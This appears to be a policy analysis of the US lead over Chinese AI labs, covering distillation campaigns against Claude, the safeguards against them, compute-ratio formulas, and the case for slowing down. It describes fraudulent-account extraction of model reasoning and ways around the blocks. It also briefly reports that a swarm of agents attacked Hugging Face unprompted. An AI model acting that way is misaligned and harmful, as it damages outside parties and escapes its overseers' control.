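The most frequently quoted figures on distillation come from DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its most powerful model had written. According to a July 2026 study cited by Hindustan Times, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The amount of data was small by the field's standards. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 itself on 6.4 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the text used to pre-train V3.

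The experiment shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one with very little compute, but it doesn't show that a Chinese lab could copy Claude or GPT the same way. The small model had plenty to learn because it started far below its teacher, whereas a top Chinese model that is six months behind can already do most of what its teacher can. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could see all of its reasoning. The test covered one narrow skill with answers that are easy to check, and the small model still got more than half of the problems wrong after training. Finally, fine-tuning builds on what a model learned in pre-training, so a company that wants a frontier model still needs enough chips to train a large base model first.

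### What the American labs allege

OpenAI was the first to complain. In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of efforts to "free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without saying who was behind it. On 23 February, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese firms had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

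The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are more than ten times as high:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

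The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, which newspapers reported as over 180 million. Anthropic also accused SenseTime, and MiniMax again, without giving a number for either. The totals cover such different periods that they can't be used to rank the firms. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's daily average.

Some exchanges had purposes other than copying reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and that most of Z.ai's exchanges went into cleaning up data it had already collected. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the responses for training, so those exchanges would have served customers too.

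All these figures come from the accuser, Anthropic, and rest on its own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also has a stake in how people read them. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the Chinese AI newsletter AI Under Heaven, reports that Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation and treat it as severely as breaches of the chip controls. But Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects on its own service, so the real total for all American models may be higher.

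The accused firms don't seem to have responded to the figures in detail. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's later claims in October. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai focuses on American motives, describing a White House memo on distillation as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and competition in it, in line with American interests. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers consider distillation unethical, because the American labs built their own models on text they took freely from the internet.

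Hardly anyone disputes that distillation happens. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of distillation, since a model can learn to do this from the many chatbot transcripts on the web.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be eight to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, or about one order of magnitude more, though CNAS concludes that the difference would be orders of magnitude. The exchanges were also not split equally between the companies. By the same method, MiniMax's share comes to 18 to 49 times R1's fine-tuning data, but DeepSeek's comes to at most 3.6 billion tokens, little more than half the size of that data.

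CNAS adds that distillation spares Chinese labs' chips, because American data centres generate the text. The saving is small. DeepSeek's H800s average 1,850 tokens a second each, so generating 400 billion tokens would take about 60,000 chip-hours, less than a quarter of what MiniMax used on RL for its M1 model. Chinese labs have enough compute to generate that much text themselves, but they lack a model good enough to write it.

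### The estimate of six and a half months

The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 16-to-1 ratio between American and Chinese labs' computing power, estimates that distillation cuts the US lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the method. The institute first estimates that the compute ratio alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses DeepSeek's R1 distillation experiments, among other evidence, to estimate that distillation closes about half of that lead.

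ChinaTalk reports no range for the estimate and calls the calibration evidence scarce. A compute ratio of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each accounts for a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to having four times as many chips. If distillation is worth only one doubling, it recovers about three months, and if it is worth a factor of eight, it recovers nearly ten. Experiments with small student models can't establish which multiple is right for a flagship model.

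The estimate leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the average of seven months that Epoch AI measured. The match is weaker support for the estimate than it appears, because Chinese labs also benefit from published methods, cheaper data and the other spillovers. If distillation accounts for the entire difference, those benefits must save no time, or something else must offset them. ChinaTalk's analyst therefore suspects that following the leader saves more than 6.5 months in total. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar proportion, telling Hindustan Times that the gap, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

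A fourfold saving in compute is a lot to expect from distillation. SemiAnalysis projects that in late 2026 the leading American labs will use about eight times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. To train a student model with only a quarter of the combined total, a lab would have to skip about five-sixths of post-training, unless distillation saved a great deal elsewhere.

### The case that the effect is oversold

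Labs can probably skip much less than that. Developers use a teacher's solutions mainly to give the student a start. The large gains come afterwards, from RL on the student's own attempts, and mixing another model's text into that stage can do harm because it contains choices the student wouldn't have made. RL needs a few early successes to build on, but a lab can get them without a teacher by sampling many attempts, keeping the best and training on those. DeepSeek showed that a teacher wasn't necessary in early 2025, when it trained a version of R1 by RL alone. The model could reason, though training it was less efficient and its output was somewhat odd to read.

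American models also learn from teachers: labs pay specialists in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such specialists. On this view, its labs query Claude because that is cheaper and quicker than hiring people, and would hire them if they had to.

This argument is convincing against the claim that Chinese progress would stop without American models. It is weaker against an estimate of the delay in months, because every substitute takes time, money or chips, and Chinese labs are especially short of chips. Skilled RL engineering, such as building varied tasks and reliable graders, also relies on American models more than it seems to. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL tasks, and that Z.ai and Xiaomi used it to grade answers.

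Sokhansanj (2026) argued in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. It might advance models near the frontier, or mostly help smaller ones. His best evidence was DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges of the three firms in February but made some of China's strongest models. He also rejected the word "theft", because the distiller never gets the model's parameters and mostly sees what any customer sees. He wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers were getting the full hidden reasoning.

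Anthropic's September disclosure weakens both points. Anthropic alleges that several firms did extract hidden reasoning, and it attributes 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in the whole February disclosure. But DeepSeek had released V4 in April, so the July exchanges can't have contributed to it. DeepSeek's record still suggests that a lab can get close to the frontier with little help from Claude, unless DeepSeek was also distilling heavily in the spring, either from Claude without being caught or from other companies' models.

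Measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS, which wants strong action against distillation, concedes that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost. Test results don't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and mathematics and worse at abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would concentrating on skills that customers pay for.

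CNAS falls back on the argument that the firms compete fiercely and know what they are doing, so they would hardly go to such lengths for nothing. This is a fair inference, but it shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost, which is low. Lambert, who makes open models himself, takes a middle position in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He says targeted distillation can bring very large gains in one area, but the campaigns that Anthropic described in February probably had very mixed effects. A benefit of about three months, equivalent to doubling a lab's compute, fits the evidence at least as well as the Institute for Progress's estimate of 6.5 months.

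Some Chinese progress can't have come from distillation, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developers designed or trained it. One example is DeepSeek's compressed attention. Another is the number format of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores its parameters as 4-bit whole numbers. Developers often convert a model to shorter numbers after training, which makes it worse, but Moonshot built the format into the model. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that this made the model much more efficient to run.

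### Catching up and overtaking

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, also objects to distillation, but unlike Anthropic, he objects because he thinks it limits the company that uses it. In July 2026 he told ByteDance's AI division to stop distilling models from outside the company. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that the method merely reproduced what Claude could already do. At best it would let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and it would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader. AI Under Heaven notes a more practical explanation from The Information, that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Both motives may have played a part. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek voiced a similar worry in 2024, saying that unless China moved from imitation to originality it would "forever be a follower".

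Zhang is right about imitation. A student can't learn from a model that doesn't exist yet or hasn't been released. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Even a perfect distiller would therefore lag by the time between the teacher's release and the end of the student's training.

But a lab can continue with RL after distillation and surpass the teacher model in areas where it can check the results. The White House said in April 2026 that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Being better at one skill is still far from leading overall, which no Chinese model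 has done.

ByteDance's decision also provides rare evidence of how much distillation helps. Zhang acknowledged that giving it up was causing the company to fall behind, Hindustan Times reports. ByteDance has more chips than most of its Chinese rivals, so a shortage of compute probably doesn't explain why it is losing ground to them. It can tolerate weaker models for a while because it earns its money from other businesses. A start-up that depends on its models for revenue would find it harder to make the same choice.

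### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which distillers value most. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists three kinds: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for repeat offenders, who must now also pay for blocked requests. Anthropic says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning, and says its own testers' success rate in recovering it fell from 54% to under 1%.

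Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7% of its revenue by doing this. An Anthropic support page warns that one of the changes can also make some honest customers' programs use significantly more tokens until the customers update them. A company would hardly accept such costs for show, though Anthropic may also expect to gain if its Chinese competitors get worse.

Cutting the data available for distillation by 99% would reduce the benefit by less than 99%. Alibaba would still have 1.5 million of its 151 million exchanges, almost twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Anthropic's research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese firms had collected. The firms can also keep using the data they already have and learn from each other's open-weight models. Anthropic says that when stronger safeguards on Claude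 Fable frustrated Z.ai's attempts to learn cyber skills from it, Z.ai turned to an older Claude model and to one from another American company.

Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills much better than others. When the answer to a maths problem is a single number, nearly all the training value is in the reasoning. Programming is less protected, as ChinaTalk points out, because the code Claude writes has to reach the developer. So do its instructions to open a file or run a test, since the developer's own computer usually carries them out. A Chinese lab can train on these visible actions, run the code to see whether it works, and continue with RL. The largest alleged campaigns also targeted programming, including nearly all of MiniMax's in February. Programming may be the skill that matters most for the race, because a model that programs well can help build its successor.

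Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards, and its figure of 90 to 99% depends on its ability to see what they are taking. Better evidence would come from the models that Chinese labs train after October 2026. If the safeguards work, those models should fall further behind on private tests, with a larger drop in mathematics and science than in programming. If ByteDance has kept to its founder's ban, the safeguards should not set it back further.

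The American rule on renting chips took effect five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so a slowdown in early 2027 could result from either. Moonshot will be a poor test because it rents much of its compute abroad. DeepSeek should be a better one, since it has mostly trained in China, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that the loss of visible reasoning is already causing it problems. But if DeepSeek trains its next model on Huawei's chips, as it reportedly plans to, the change of hardware could also cause a delay.

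## Turning a compute ratio into months of lead

Chip counts produce ratios, such as 16 to 1 between the leading American and Chinese labs, but the debate over slowing down is about months. A short formula converts a ratio into months using effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. For example, a lab that needs only a third as much compute for the same result has three times as much effective compute.

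### The formula

Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of G each year on both sides, and that the leader always has R times as much as the follower. After t years, the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of G^t. The follower reaches the level the leader has today when

G^t = R

Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln G

If each year physical compute grows fivefold and algorithms and data become three times as efficient, then G = 5 × 3 = 15. If the leader has 16 times the follower's compute, R = 16 and the lag is 12 × ln 16 ÷ ln 15, or about 12 months. The lag is close to a year because 16 is close to G, the growth in one year.

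The table gives the lag in months for other values. A ratio of 7 is roughly Bernstein's figure for the two countries, and 50 is 80,000 Hours' figure for production.

| Compute ratio R | G = 5 | G = 15 | G = 30 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 | 21 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 29 | 17 | 14 | 12 |

The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so large disagreements about chips lead to fairly small disagreements about the lag. Increasing R about sevenfold, from 7 to 50, roughly doubles the lag. With G at 15, each doubling of R adds about three months, so a follower that quadruples its compute, moving R from 16 to 4, removes about six months of its lag.

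The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, that both have the same algorithms at the same time, and that effective compute alone determines capability. If all of this holds, the lag never changes, and the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal.

The Institute for Progress estimated that a compute ratio of 16 would give a lead of about 13 months. The formula gives that result if G is about 13, which is close to the value in the worked example. ChinaTalk says the institute based its estimate on how capabilities have historically scaled with compute, which is consistent with the formula. But this value of G is inferred from the two published numbers, and the institute may have reached its estimate another way.

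Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, gives a rougher conversion, equating a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. One year corresponds to a G of 10, which is reasonable. Two years corresponds to a G of just over 3, which would mean, for example, that compute tripled each year while methods didn't improve. A lead near one year is therefore more plausible.

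### Choosing the growth rate

Fivefold growth in physical compute is hard to sustain. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's output implies that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow only two- to threefold in 2026. Training runs can grow faster than the stock only while companies give each run a larger share of their chips. If labs' compute grew 2.5-fold a year and methods improved threefold, G would be 7.5, and a ratio of 16 would mean a lag of more than 16 months.

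The threefold rate for algorithms and data in the worked example, however, covers only pre-training. Epoch AI's guess for all training is tenfold. With compute still growing fivefold, that raises G to 50 and shortens the lag to nine months for a compute ratio of 16. The range around that guess gives lags of six to 14 months. The median catch-up rate of 16 times a year in Epoch AI's data gives a lag of seven to eight months.

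That last result makes no separate allowance for distillation, yet it almost equals the average lag that Epoch AI has measured. Catch-up efficiency probably includes some of distillation's effect, so the match doesn't show that distillation is unimportant. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress, so distillation can't account for all of it. A calculation that uses the fast catch-up rate and then subtracts months for distillation may count the same savings twice.

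### Thirteen months predicted, seven measured

Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, about six months shorter than the Institute for Progress predicted from compute. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. For that to be right, distillation would have to help as much as about a fourfold increase in compute.

Some evidence supports savings of that size. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho points to Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers used distillation among other methods, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. With G at 15, a sixfold saving would be worth about eight months and a threefold saving about five. Ho guesses, without much confidence, that Chinese labs and others short of compute can narrow a tenfold gap "several times" by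 learning from frontier models, but can't close it.

In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, observes that the best Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025. It argues that a regular cycle from distillation to release explains this better than independent innovation does. But the formula also produces a steady lag without any distillation, as long as the compute ratio and the growth rate stay the same. Ho thinks the overall compute gap probably hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has stayed similar.

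The timing is harder to explain if distillation has a large effect. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged more than ten times as many exchanges as it had in February. Yet when Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 that autumn, it still found a gap of six to seven months. American labs' compute advantage may have grown at the same time, or the additional exchanges may have added little to what Chinese labs had already learned.

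Shared research methods can't explain the shortfall, because the formula already assumes that Chinese labs get every new method immediately. If methods took three months to reach them, the predicted lag would be about a month longer. Cheaper data and skipped experiments could help explain it, because they let a follower get more from each chip. MiniMax, and to a lesser degree Z.ai, put a larger share of their R&D computing into final training runs than OpenAI did. If the final run determines capability, a larger share has the same effect as more chips, and would shorten the lag by about one month for a lab that divides its computing like Z.ai and almost four for one like MiniMax.

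Chinese labs might also have more chips than the institute counted, but they would need more than three times as many to explain the whole shortfall. ChinaTalk's highest estimate for all of China is only 1.7 times its central one, which would shorten the predicted lag by a little over two months. Using the ratio between countries instead of labs shortens it more, since a ratio of 7 predicts a lag of only nine months, but much of the national total isn't available to frontier labs.

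Part of the difference may come from the measurements. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, and ChinaTalk's adjustment for unreleased models raises Epoch AI's average to nine months. The forward-looking gap also seems longer. scaling01 forecasts that matching Mythos Preview will take 8.5 to 11 months, which is fairly close to what the formula predicts from compute.

Compute alone would suggest a lag of 13 months, but the measured lag is nine, which leaves four months to explain. Putting more of the budget into final runs could account for one to four of those months, and uncounted chips for up to two. The three months that seemed plausible for distillation would fit in the remainder, but the institute's 6.5 months would not, unless the lag expected from compute alone is longer than 13 months.

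Compute is a poor guide to the order of individual labs. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 within a month on a fifth of the training compute, though the formula would put a lab with that little compute seven months behind. Within China, ByteDance has far more chips than Moonshot, but Moonshot made the best-scoring Chinese models of July and November 2026. Differences in skill, priorities and willingness to distil can therefore shift a lab's position by as much as the six months under dispute. The formula should work better for comparing whole countries, because the best of several labs sets each country's frontier, so one badly run lab affects the result less.

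The explanations lead to different expectations for 2027:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Labs that distilled heavily fall behind after the safeguards of October 2026, while ByteDance, which has stopped, does not |
| Uncounted chips abroad | Labs that rent abroad, such as Moonshot, fall behind after the rental rule of November 2026, and DeepSeek much less |
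| Flattering tests | The same Chinese models show a longer lag on new private tests than on public ones |
| Catch-up faster than assumed | The lag stays near seven months even if distillation and rentals both decline |

The newsletter Interconnected predicts that measures against distillation will hurt China's big technology companies less than its start-ups, because the big companies have plenty of their own data. It pointed out that Anthropic had not accused any big company of distillation, but Anthropic has since attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba. Alibaba evidently wanted Claude's data despite having its own, so ByteDance is a better test of whether a large company can do without distillation.

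### Growth at different rates

When the two sides grow at different rates, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps separate. The backward-looking gap depends on how fast the leader has been growing, and the forward-looking gap on how fast the follower will grow:

backward-looking gap = 12 × ln R ÷ ln(leader's G)

forward-looking gap = 12 × ln R ÷ ln(follower's G)

Suppose that American labs' compute grows fivefold a year and Chinese labs' threefold, while both benefit from a threefold yearly improvement in methods. G is then 15 for the leader and 9 for the follower. With a compute ratio of 16, the leader was at the follower's present level 12 months ago, but the follower will need 15 months to reach the leader's present level. After two years at these rates, the ratio is 44 and the two gaps are 17 and 21 months.

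The gap in chip production may well widen. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which the total computing power Huawei produces falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. If China relied only on Huawei and the US only on Nvidia, the ratio for new chips would double in a year and the lag would eventually grow by about three months. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projects that the multiple could reach 17 by 2027. Epoch AI, by contrast, looked at past chips and found in 2025 that Chinese hardware had been closing the gap on several measures of computing power and data transfer. The lag between models depends only on total computing power.

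Chinese labs also stand to lose rented chips. Rentals made up 36% of ChinaTalk's total for national compute at the end of 2025. Losing all of them would raise a compute ratio from 16 to 25 and add two months to the lag. Labs probably depend on rentals more than the country as a whole does. If half of their compute is rented, the loss would add three months instead of two. These figures are for a complete cut-off, but BIS may still license some rentals.

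Under the formula, the loss of rentals alone adds two or three months to today's US lead of six or seven, for a total of eight to ten months. That is close to the nine months Tom's Hardware suggested. The full effect will take time to appear, because in early 2027 Chinese labs can still release models they had already trained on rented chips.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems that do AI research could change the formula the most, and they would mainly help the companies with the best models and the most chips. Epoch AI therefore thinks the capability gap could widen in the next few years even if the compute gap stays fixed.

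It is unclear whether this has started. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found only limited evidence that it has. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models are on a faster trend than earlier ones, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, models given about as much time as two human researchers improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the humans. That is impressive for one well-defined project, but it doesn't show how much faster a whole laboratory would work.

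The effect on the lag depends on whether the resulting ideas spread. Suppose again that the ratio is 16 and G is 15, and that AI researchers double the yearly improvement in the leader's methods, from threefold to sixfold. If the follower gets the same improvements, G is 30 for both and the lag eventually falls from 12 months to ten. If the leader keeps them secret, its advantage in effective compute doubles to 32 after a year, and the follower then needs more than 15 months to reach the leader's level. Evaluators usually publish the backward-looking gap, which would not show this first year of widening. It would still be 12 months, because the follower would only have reached the level that the leader had just before the acceleration began.

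The AI Futures Project considers a much larger acceleration. In its model, AI researchers as good as the best humans multiply the available talent by 1,000, but progress becomes only 25 times as fast because experiments still need chips. At that speed, a leader with a six-month advantage could make as much progress in those months as the industry now makes in more than 12 years. Fist and colleagues say that full automation might instead only keep the present trend going, because of compute bottlenecks and diminishing returns to research.

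Diminishing returns reduce the value of a lead without changing its length. If each doubling of effective compute brings a smaller improvement than the last, the follower still needs the same number of months to reach the leader's level of effective compute, but the difference in what the two models can do becomes smaller. If growth slows, the lag in months gets longer. With compute doubling each year instead of growing fivefold, G would be 6 and a ratio of 16 would mean 19 months. A country could therefore have a longer lead in months and a smaller practical advantage at the same time.

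### Forecasts to 2028

| Forecast | American lead | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 3 to 6 months through 2028 | China pools its compute, and US controls continue to leak |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Unlikely to narrow much in two to three years | Controls hold, and Chinese chip production grows slowly |
| Anthropic, first scenario, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months in 2028, and growing | The US closes gaps in chip controls and curbs distillation |
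| Anthropic, second scenario, May 2026 | A few months in 2028 | Distillation and overseas access continue, and the US loosens chip controls |

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. It forecast a short lead because it expected China to put 10% of the world's compute into a single national project from 2026, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20%. That ratio of at most 2 gives a lead of two or three months in the formula with G at 15. The group put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's compute, so without pooling, an American leader with 15 to 20% would be 12 or 13 months ahead of it.

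There was little sign of such pooling by November 2026, yet the measured lag of six to eight months is only slightly longer than the forecast. Copying may have had the effect that the group expected from pooling. The group had anticipated theft of algorithms and model parameters, but the best-documented form of copying since then has been distillation through ordinary accounts.

The group also underestimated Chinese chipmaking. It expected Huawei to keep relying on smuggled TSMC processors, and it expected significant Chinese production to begin in the early 2030s. But by 2026, SMIC was supplying most of Huawei's new processors. Patel and colleagues made a similar mistake about memory when they forecast a collapse in Huawei's output. Neither error affects the lag much yet, because Huawei's output is still so small compared with Nvidia's.

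Anthropic's first scenario needs more than a large advantage in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With G at 15, that ratio produces a lead of 10 to 11 months, close to the low end of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of G squared, or 225. With a more realistic ratio, a lead that long would be possible only if growth were much slower or American labs found better methods and kept them from spreading. Anthropic expects the latter because it thinks labs with more compute will discover more methods, with growing help from their own models.

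The rental rule and the new safeguards against distillation have made the second scenario less likely than when Anthropic published it in May. However, smuggling continues, and the US government has allowed sales of the H200. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and both scenarios support the policies it recommends.

The most optimistic credible case for Chinese supply before 2028 relies on foreign chips. In Epoch AI's generous scenario, Huawei makes up to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which requires its output to slightly more than double each year. At that pace it would make about four million in 2028, when Epoch AI expects around 100 million from Nvidia. The ratio would be 25 to 1, almost the same as in 2026. Huawei would start to gain on Nvidia only after 2028. If Nvidia's output then stopped growing, which is unlikely, the ratio in 2030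 would be below 6 to 1 and the lag from compute alone would be about eight months.

Foreign chips could change the ratio sooner. The leading American labs had about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To cut the ratio from 16 to 4, Chinese labs would have needed roughly 1.1 million more H100-equivalents than they had. They could have bought that much compute as H200s if both governments had allowed it, which would have cut about six months from their measured lag of seven months. But the number they need rises as American labs install more chips.

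Epoch AI's forecast has held up best so far. The gap hasn't narrowed much since April, and the new limits on rentals remove one way Ho thought China could get more compute. Tang Jie of Z.ai, whom Epoch AI quotes, has said that the gap may be widening. Heim predicted in 2025 that China would match the best American models that year, but it didn't. 80,000 Hours expected a Chinese equivalent to Mythos within months, and none has appeared yet.

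## What the estimate supports in the argument over slowing down

Dario Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows, so it matters a great deal whether that lead is six months or two years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and progress has sped up since about the summer of 2026. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

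He does not want training to stop. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his main passage on China. As premises, the argument is:

1. AI is advancing faster than developers can make it safe, so they should slow down.
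2. A Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and China could dominate democracies militarily.
3. If democracies slow down, Chinese developers will keep going.
4. Democracies can therefore slow down by no more than their lead.

Conclusion: democracies should make their lead as large as possible, to have more time for safety.

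At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that American companies couldn't slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he thought they could slow down, within limits.

### How long a lead lasts

The limit in the fourth premise applies to the total delay, so a mild slowdown can go on much longer than a full stop. If 1 is the speed at which each side progresses now,

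months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

A seven-month lead lasts seven months if American labs stop completely, 14 months if they work at half speed and 28 months if they work at three-quarters speed. In each case, American models end up seven months behind where they would have been without the slowdown.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Even one year is longer than the present lead of seven months, so if the third premise is true, democracies can't slow down for that long on their own. Lengthening the lead to 12 months through chips alone would require roughly tripling the present compute ratio, according to the formula that converts ratios into months with G = 15. Cutting off every chip that Chinese companies rent abroad would add only about half of the five months needed.

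The third premise is therefore decisive. If Chinese labs also drop to three-quarters speed while American labs work at half speed, the seven-month lead lasts 28 months instead of 14. If both sides slow down equally, the lead never runs out. Astral Codex Ten points out that this is why most people who want a complete pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

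If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs could slow down too, even without a treaty, because they learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow. It considers what would happen to Chinese AI if the American government limited what labs may use, or if American labs kept working but released their models later. It concludes that slowing down threatens the American lead less than many people think, and that the United States could therefore regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

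### Limits on compute or automated research

Suppose a new rule takes away half of American labs' compute once, after which it grows as fast as before. With G = 15, this costs

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 3 months

A lead of seven months would fall to four. The labs would have to give up almost four-fifths of their compute before the whole lead disappeared. The loss is this small because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. ChinaTalk also concludes that such limits would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

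The loss could be smaller still. Labs with half the compute would run fewer experiments and find fewer new methods, some of which would have reached China. If methods everywhere then improved twofold a year instead of threefold, to use an invented figure, G would fall from 15 to 10. With the original compute ratio of 16, the formula gives a lag of 12.3 months. Halving American compute reduces the lag to 9.2 months if methods keep improving as before, but only to 10.8 if they slow down, because China's own slower progress offsets about half of the loss.

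A cap on growth would reduce the American lead far more than a one-off cut. If American labs' compute stayed at its present level while Chinese labs' compute tripled each year, a forward-looking lead of seven months would be gone in 14 months. A rule with a fixed ceiling would therefore need regular revision or an end date.

Limits on automated research are harder to assess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Automation would probably increase the American lead, so a limit would mainly forgo an advantage that American labs don't yet have.

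The danger is that Chinese labs, which the limit wouldn't bind, might automate their own research once their models are good enough. A lead of months gives little protection against a rival that suddenly speeds up. In the AI Futures Project's model, full automation makes progress 25 times as fast, and at that speed a follower would make up seven months in about nine days. Chinese labs would presumably speed up less because they have fewer chips for experiments. Even so, an American speed limit on self-improvement is safe only while Chinese models are too weak to automate research, or if China accepts a similar limit.

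### Holding models back

In ChinaTalk's other case, American labs develop models at the usual speed but test them longer before release, so Chinese labs wait longer for new models to learn from. The table shows how a six-month wait before release would affect a seven-month lead, assuming for simplicity that American labs now release each model as soon as they finish it.

| Progress that Chinese labs lose | Lead in released models | Lead including unreleased models |
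|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 7 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The delay would leave the true lead unchanged if Chinese progress didn't depend on American models at all, and would nearly double it if progress depended on them completely. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true lead and possibly widen it. The full effect would take time to appear, since Chinese labs could keep learning from models that are already public. A delay also can't set a lab back by more than the lab gains from following.

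The middle row seems more likely than either extreme. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, recounts telling the New York Times that distillation alone didn't explain the quality of Chinese models and that there was real innovation. DeepSeek's memory-saving methods support his view. But ByteDance fell behind after it gave up distillation, so some of the dependence on distillation is real too.

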